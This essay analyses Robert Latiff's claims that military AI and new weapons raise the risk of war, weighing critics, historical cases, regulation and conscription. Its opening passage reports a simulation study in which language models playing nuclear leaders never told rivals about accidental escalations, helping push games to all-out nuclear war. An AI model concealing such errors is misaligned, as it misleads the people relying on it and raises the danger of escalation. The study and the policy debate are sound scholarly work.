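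Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested one step in the mechanism, the misreading of an accident. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action. On 46 turns, spread across 18 of the games, the program simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew. Payne's instructions invited the models to consider telling their rivals, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. In two of the three cases where a model reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy told Khrushchev that an American plane had strayed over Soviet territory because of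 a navigational error. The experiment shows that AI systems can reproduce the misreading that Latiff fears, but it does not show how often real accidents happen, because Payne built them into the game. The models also played leaders, whereas armed forces use them as advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed models' decisions.

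### Which kind of AI?

Reichberg complained that Latiff was "tarring the entire endeavor" of military AI when most of his objections apply to recent systems. The Aegis system, which defends warships against missiles, relies mainly on older, knowledge-based software that engineers understand well. The Navy has tested the system and refined the crews' training over many years. Neural networks instead learn from large amounts of data, and even their designers often cannot trace how the networks reach a result.

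Latiff called this "a valid comment". He now distinguishes systems built on professional expertise and orderly data from those trained on huge, possibly biased datasets. He also worries less about AI in a predictable field such as logistics than about AI in combat.

The concession improves his argument, but the kind of accident he describes can also happen with old, well-understood software. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was descending to attack them. Neither Aegis nor the software in Petrov's bunker was a neural network. Opaque AI increases the danger, but time pressure and a mistaken view of the situation can cause a disaster without it.

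### Cheap war

Latiff's argument about choice begins with the seductive appeal of technology, already a theme of *Future War*. In *Book excerpt* (2022), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he writes that superweapons "seduce us into thinking we are invincible". He had helped promote such technology himself. In 1986 he and other officers spent days on a few words for President Reagan's State of the Union speech, in which Reagan announced an aircraft that would fly around the world at enormous speed. The Lockheed engineer Ben Rich later doubted that anyone could build it in fifty years, let alone the three that its supporters advertised. The episode did not lead to war, but it shows how easily leaders believe in a weapon that does not exist.

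Latiff cites the political scientist Jonathan Caverley, who calculated that an increase of one standard deviation in average defense spending goes with a fourfold increase in the risk of military aggression. But governments that expect to fight also spend more beforehand, so the spending may not be the cause. Defense budgets are also a poor measure of how much leaders believe in new technology.

Latiff's argument also rests on his earlier worry that leaders will start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, restates this in economic terms in *Cheap War and What It Will Do* (2024): when the price of something falls, people want more of it. He acknowledges that American wars have cost trillions of dollars, but argues that the voters and politicians who decide on war now bear less of the burden, because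 the government borrows the money and only about one percent of the population serves in the military.

Latiff's statements on this point seem to conflict. Jenkins quotes him as writing that new technologies "make war easier", while the University of Notre Dame reports his view that the public has been wrongly led to believe this. Both can be true if technology makes wars easier to start but no easier to finish. A government does not know beforehand how much it will lose in a war, because that depends partly on the enemy.

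In 2011, the Obama administration argued that it did not need approval from Congress to continue its air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were involved and American forces faced little danger. The low risk removed one obstacle to fighting, but the campaign might still have begun without advanced weapons.

Bratton doubts that American officers think war is easy. In twenty years of teaching them, he has rarely heard one say that future conflicts would be easy. His experience is useful evidence about officers, but Latiff's complaint is mainly about elected politicians, who decide whether to fight.

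### Does technology cause war at all?

Lucas rejects the whole inference. He argues that wars have political and economic causes and happen when governments fail to settle their disputes. Technology changes how destructive wars are and often who wins, but there is no decisive evidence that it changes how often they occur.

Lucas gives examples, from several centuries, of military technology that did not lead to war. Galileo's telescope helped the Venetian navy, but it did not cause more naval wars. The United States built tactical nuclear weapons because the larger ones were too destructive to use, and nobody has used the smaller ones either. Precision-guided bombs helped end the Gulf War of 1991, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Neither Russia's invasion of Ukraine nor the Hamas attack of October 2023 happened because someone had invented a new weapon. Lucas challenges readers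 to name a war that countries fought because they had drones or precision weapons, and says there are none.

This is a good challenge, but the standard is too high. Latiff needs only cases in which leaders who already had a political motive would have held back without their new weapons, not a war caused by technology alone. Lucas cannot rule out such cases by pointing to the political motive. He also says that nuclear weapons probably prevented a third world war. If so, technology can prevent wars, which makes it harder to insist that it could never make them more likely.

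Reichberg finds both of Latiff's arguments plausible but wants evidence. He uses an article by Nathan Leys to show that unmanned weapons might calm a crisis. A president can hardly ignore the death of an American pilot, but Leys writes that destroyed autonomous weapons "do not have grieving families". If such a weapon crosses a border, its owner can also blame a malfunction, which gives both governments an excuse not to retaliate.

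The first point fits an incident in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a government may send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and its opponent may be more willing to shoot at a drone, so there could be more incidents even if each is less dangerous. The excuse of a malfunction also works only if the other side believes it, and no model in Payne's simulations used it.

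### Latiff's narrower claim

In 2022 Latiff wrote that new technologies "may actually increase the chances of war". Two years later he partly withdrew this claim, telling Lucas that he "could not agree more" that wars have political causes, and that if he had said technology causes more of them, he had sent the wrong message. He believes instead that an unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, though he admitted that this is "hard to prove".

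The new claim is more plausible. It also answers a point that Reichberg took from the scholar Stephanie Carvin, that the American fascination with weapons may matter more than the weapons themselves, so another country with the same arsenal might behave differently.

Latiff's examples are weaker. He says Vladimir Putin announced a series of supposedly unstoppable missiles in the months before he invaded Ukraine, and that believing his own boasts may have influenced him. But Putin had presented most of those missiles in March 2018, almost four years before the invasion. Latiff also suggests faith in technology gave Israel a false sense of invulnerability before the Hamas attack. That may well be true, but it would explain why Israel was unprepared, whereas Latiff's claim is about why leaders choose to attack.

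Latiff treats nuclear weapons as a special case when Lucas points out that they have deterred war. Yet in the same essay he uses the atomic bomb to show that building a weapon creates pressure to use it, quoting Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the decision "was implicit in the project". If nuclear weapons are too unusual to be evidence against his argument, he should not use them to support it.

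Historians could test the narrower claim, at least for older wars, by searching the records of cabinets and general staffs for leaders who counted on a new weapon and for signs that they would have hesitated without it. The Russian records that might show this for the war in Ukraine remain closed.

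## Latiff's remedies and what governments have done, up to 2026

Latiff would let armed forces keep using AI, but he would regulate how they build, test and use it, and negotiate limits with rivals. He also wants ordinary Americans to share enough of the burden of war that they take an interest in it.

### Regulation instead of a ban

Reichberg asked whether it would be best simply to ban machine learning from military targeting. Latiff replied in 2024 that a ban on AI in weapons would be "neither feasible nor advisable". He thinks such weapons are useful, could give the leading forces an advantage, and have a role in war "under proper command and control". This is compatible with his objection to machines that decide to kill, since software can find and track a target while a person gives the order. But his position depends on rules to keep the tracking separate from the decision to kill.

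The history of land mines supports him on whether a ban is feasible. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel quoted by Task & Purpose, considers mines an early autonomous weapon because, once placed, a mine "cannot distinguish friend from foe". Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five of Russia's neighbors gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise not cover the armed forces that matter most. Reichberg calls the campaigns for such a ban "increasingly quixotic", though he wants states to keep computers out of command over nuclear weapons.

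Latiff's claim that a ban would be inadvisable is harder to reconcile with his own account of arms races, in which rivals soon copy American weapons. If a ban bound every country and could be enforced, an advantage lasting a few years would be a poor reason to reject it.

Latiff wants strict requirements in regulations, contracts and operating procedures, from research through deployment, rather than a ban. The Pentagon has published policy on autonomy since 2012, along with principles for AI, but he complains that it has not turned them into firm requirements. Contractors do most defense research, and he writes that "words are meaningless" if a principle is not in the contract.

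Reichberg thinks the Pentagon deserves more credit. He points to the 2023 version of its binding policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics cited in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* find that wording vague and object that a senior official can grant a waiver. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists adds there that the directive does not specifically cover nuclear weapons.

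Reichberg and Latiff are mostly talking about different people. The directive binds officials, whereas a company is bound by its contract.

Latiff points to European rules as "specific and enforceable", though the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Act shows that governments can write enforceable rules for AI, but not that they will accept such rules for their own weapons. Rules for weapons would also need to fit the technology. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Lushenko, Rajan and Badman, 2025) calls for regulation based on technical knowledge of these systems.

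### Testing before and after deployment

Latiff supports Lucas's call for intense testing and evaluation of AI in weapons. The 1991 air war against Iraq shows why buyers should not rely on sellers' promises. The Pentagon and its contractors claimed that a laser-guided bomb could destroy a target with a single hit. But The Nation (2026) reports that congressional auditors found aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed.

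A system that learns from data is much harder to test than a bomb. Developers may change its behavior whenever they retrain it, and no test range can reproduce every situation it will encounter. The head of a Norwegian defense company told Reichberg that testing an advanced military system can take eight years or more, while AI companies replace their language models within months. A government that fears falling behind will be tempted to cut the tests short.

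Reichberg describes a proposal by the scholars Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic that governments publish their testing requirements. Rivals could then see that they would not fall behind by testing carefully too. They would still have to believe that the published requirements were the real ones, which is difficult when the test results are secret.

American policy has moved away from what Latiff wants. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, which will leave fewer people to check contractors' claims.

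### The dispute with Anthropic

Contract terms became a public issue in 2026. In 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts to several developers of large language models to give officers chatbots for administrative work. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon then wanted to use the models for command and control as well. The Trump administration pressed one of the companies, Anthropic, to remove safeguards that prevented its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons.

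Here a contractor had imposed a limit on the government, the reverse of Latiff's proposal that the government, as the customer, impose limits on its contractors. The Pentagon can use contract terms to impose a rule on a company, but they are a poor way to establish a rule that the Pentagon does not want, because it can look for another supplier.

Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, argued in *A retired general's warning* (2026) that America cannot fight an AI arms race with technology it does not control. His concern is reasonable because commanders cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may restrict it, and voters cannot remove a company's executives as they can the politicians who decide how to fight.

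Still, controlling a model does not make it reliable. In *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus reprinted comments by Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan wrote that nobody should consider any current language model for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He objected to the models "in their current form", so better ones might change his mind, just as better testing might answer Latiff's practical objection of 2017.

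### Approving targets in the Iran war

Requiring a human to approve every attack does little good if the human has no time to think. The war with Iran, in which American destroyers were firing Tomahawk missiles by February 28, 2026, brought this problem before Congress. By September, a deadly strike on a school in Iran had drawn attention to the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. At a hearing that month, witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Natalie Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

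The strike alone does not show that Latiff was right to worry about people approving attacks at machine speed. Air forces hit the wrong buildings long before software recommended targets. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. Before blaming automation for the strike on the school, investigators would need to establish whether software proposed the target, what the approving officer saw, and how long the officer had to decide.

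Investigators would also need to know how often officers rejected the software's recommendations. If officers approved nearly all of them, the software might be very accurate, or the officers might not be checking. Investigators could find out which by looking at what the approved targets later turned out to be.

Directive 3000.09 helps little here, because software that only recommends targets does not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons. Jenkins suggests adding "friction" to military decisions. That would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, but buildings do not move, so commanders would often have time for a second person to check the evidence before striking one. This check would not settle whether the attack made sense. The Nation warned that without firm policy, AI could lead forces to focus on hitting targets quickly instead of asking why they had chosen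 them.

### Negotiating with Russia and China

Latiff wants governments to begin arms control talks on military AI, and in *Future Peace* he asks them to focus on safety, especially in cyber and autonomous weapons. Reichberg thinks safety is a promising subject for these talks because every government wants to protect its own people and avoid an accidental war. He cites Danzig, who compares AI and cyber weapons to biological weapons, which can spread and harm the side that released them.

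Latiff thinks the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needs updating. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons there or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. In *Robert Latiff on the worsening international security situation in space*, John Mecklin (2022) interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about countries competing for military and commercial advantage in space. Soon after they spoke, Russia acknowledged an anti-satellite test whose debris could threaten the International Space Station.

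University of Colorado Boulder's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff* lists Latiff as a speaker at the university's 2026 Conference on World Affairs. He also belongs to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the board moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In the *Bulletin*'s *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control.

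The board also warned that Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense with interceptors in space, would deepen an arms race. It called the plan essentially a second round of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the program Latiff had worked on in the 1980s. This was a joint statement, so the wording may not be Latiff's own.

Bratton asked whether it would be enough for the United States alone to follow Latiff's advice. Latiff admitted this would not make the world peaceful, but he thinks other countries often follow America's lead. He described Russia as willing to use any type of weapon "without regard to moral issues". In his view, China is modernizing its forces at a "blistering rate" and acting more aggressively in the South China Sea, but seems somewhat more restrained.

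In Latiff's own account of the rivalry, other countries have followed the American lead in weapons, not in restraint. In passages of *Future Peace* quoted by the University of Notre Dame, he writes that China and Russia saw American forces defeat Iraq in 1991 and 2003, resolved not to be dominated in the same way, and modernized while the United States was chasing terrorists. If the United States showed restraint, a rival might follow its example or use the opportunity to catch up.

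The history of biological weapons supports both possibilities. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and within three years the two countries had signed a treaty banning them. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built a huge biological weapons program.

AI would be even harder to inspect, since a software update could turn a drone that needs permission to fire into one that does not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that international limits on AI would be hard to verify, and also recommends limits that countries impose on themselves. Such limits are most plausible where a country benefits from its own restraint whatever its rivals do, as when it prevents its own computers from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

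That shared interest has produced some agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). But this leaves room for AI in the advice that leaders receive. The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision, but that decision-support systems for nuclear weapons might include AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists board warned that relying too heavily on opaque systems could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision.

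The wider talks in Geneva, held under a UN convention on conventional weapons, have moved slowly, and Reichberg wrote in 2024 that they had "largely broken down". They require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia against, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, but the vote could not oblige any country to limit its weapons.

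### Making the public pay attention

Latiff ended *Future War* by urging citizens to take more interest in war, and he returned to the subject in *Future Peace*. He told the University of Notre Dame that many Americans had become "fairly blasé" about conflicts. He blamed distant wars, deployments the government keeps quiet, and poor civics teaching. He wrote that if the public is uninterested, Congress will be equally uninterested in restraining the president.

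He made his fullest case in *Committed to the Fight?* (Dakota Digital Review, 2022). He cites a survey from the 2018 election season in which 40 percent of voters did not know that the United States was still fighting in Afghanistan. In surveys of Americans aged 18 to 29, most supported using the military in various crises, but only 15 percent were willing to serve. Latiff thinks it unfair that so few people bore the burden of nearly two decades of war. He also suggests that a professional force with few ties to the public has to show that it is still needed, and that "one way to demonstrate that relevance is to fight wars".

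Latiff proposes conscription for everyone, with "no exceptions". He doubts that young Americans would have put up with a draft for two decades to support the Iraqi and Afghan armies. In January 2020, after an American drone killed a senior Iranian military official, young men across the United States began to worry about a draft. Latiff takes this as evidence that the prospect of service gets people's attention.

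The historical evidence better supports the narrower claim that a draft may help to end a war without preventing it. The United States sent conscripts to Vietnam and the Soviet Union sent them to Afghanistan, and both fought for years. Latiff cites these wars to show that the burden eventually becomes more than an aggressor will accept. He also notes that Russia and China have conscription, which has not kept Russia from invading its neighbor. Sharing the burden can restrain a government only if the people who bear it can vote that government out or otherwise force it to respond.

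Universal service would also have to include civilian work, because about four million Americans turn 18 each year and the whole active-duty force has about 1.3 million members. A national commission that Congress created in 2017 considered this option. Latiff complains that the responsible congressional committee never discussed the commission's recommendations in public. But someone who spends the year working in a hospital does not face the danger that is supposed to make people think about war. Replacing soldiers with robots would weaken the effect further.

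Latiff also mentions the writer Amy Shafer's idea that the draft should return if Congress fails to renew its authorization for military force each year. This could backfire, since a legislator who opposed the draft would have a reason to vote to continue the war.

Jenkins offers a different way to make voters face the consequences of war. All citizens of military age would vote on whether to go to war, and only those who voted yes could be drafted to fight it. The vote resembles the Ludlow Amendment, which members of Congress proposed several times between 1935 and 1940 and which made an exception for attacks on the United States. The draft rule appears in Robert Heinlein's fiction. Jenkins argues that the plan would spread the burden more fairly than a volunteer force, which may recruit people who have few other options.

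He also raises the most serious objection himself. Someone may believe that a war is just but vote no to avoid being drafted. Jenkins replies that people who support a burdensome policy may reasonably be the first to bear its burdens. But the government would have to know how each person voted, which would end the secret ballot. Citizens too old to serve would have no say. And presidents could avoid the vote by calling a conflict something other than a war, much as the Obama administration avoided a vote in Congress over Libya.

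Latiff thought the plan was no more workable than an ordinary draft, and no fairer, because it would excuse everyone who voted no. He cares less about fairness than about giving every family a stake in the decision, including those who oppose the war.

Latiff concedes that the United States is highly unlikely to adopt any form of conscription without a direct attack on the country, but he asks for a public discussion of the idea. Better education, his other long-term remedy, would take generations. He supports it with studies from 1948 to 1958 that linked low education with intolerance and extreme nationalism. Those studies are old and concern attitudes, not decisions to fight, and the officials who took the United States into Vietnam were well educated. Civics lessons might do more by teaching people what Congress can refuse to fund or authorize.
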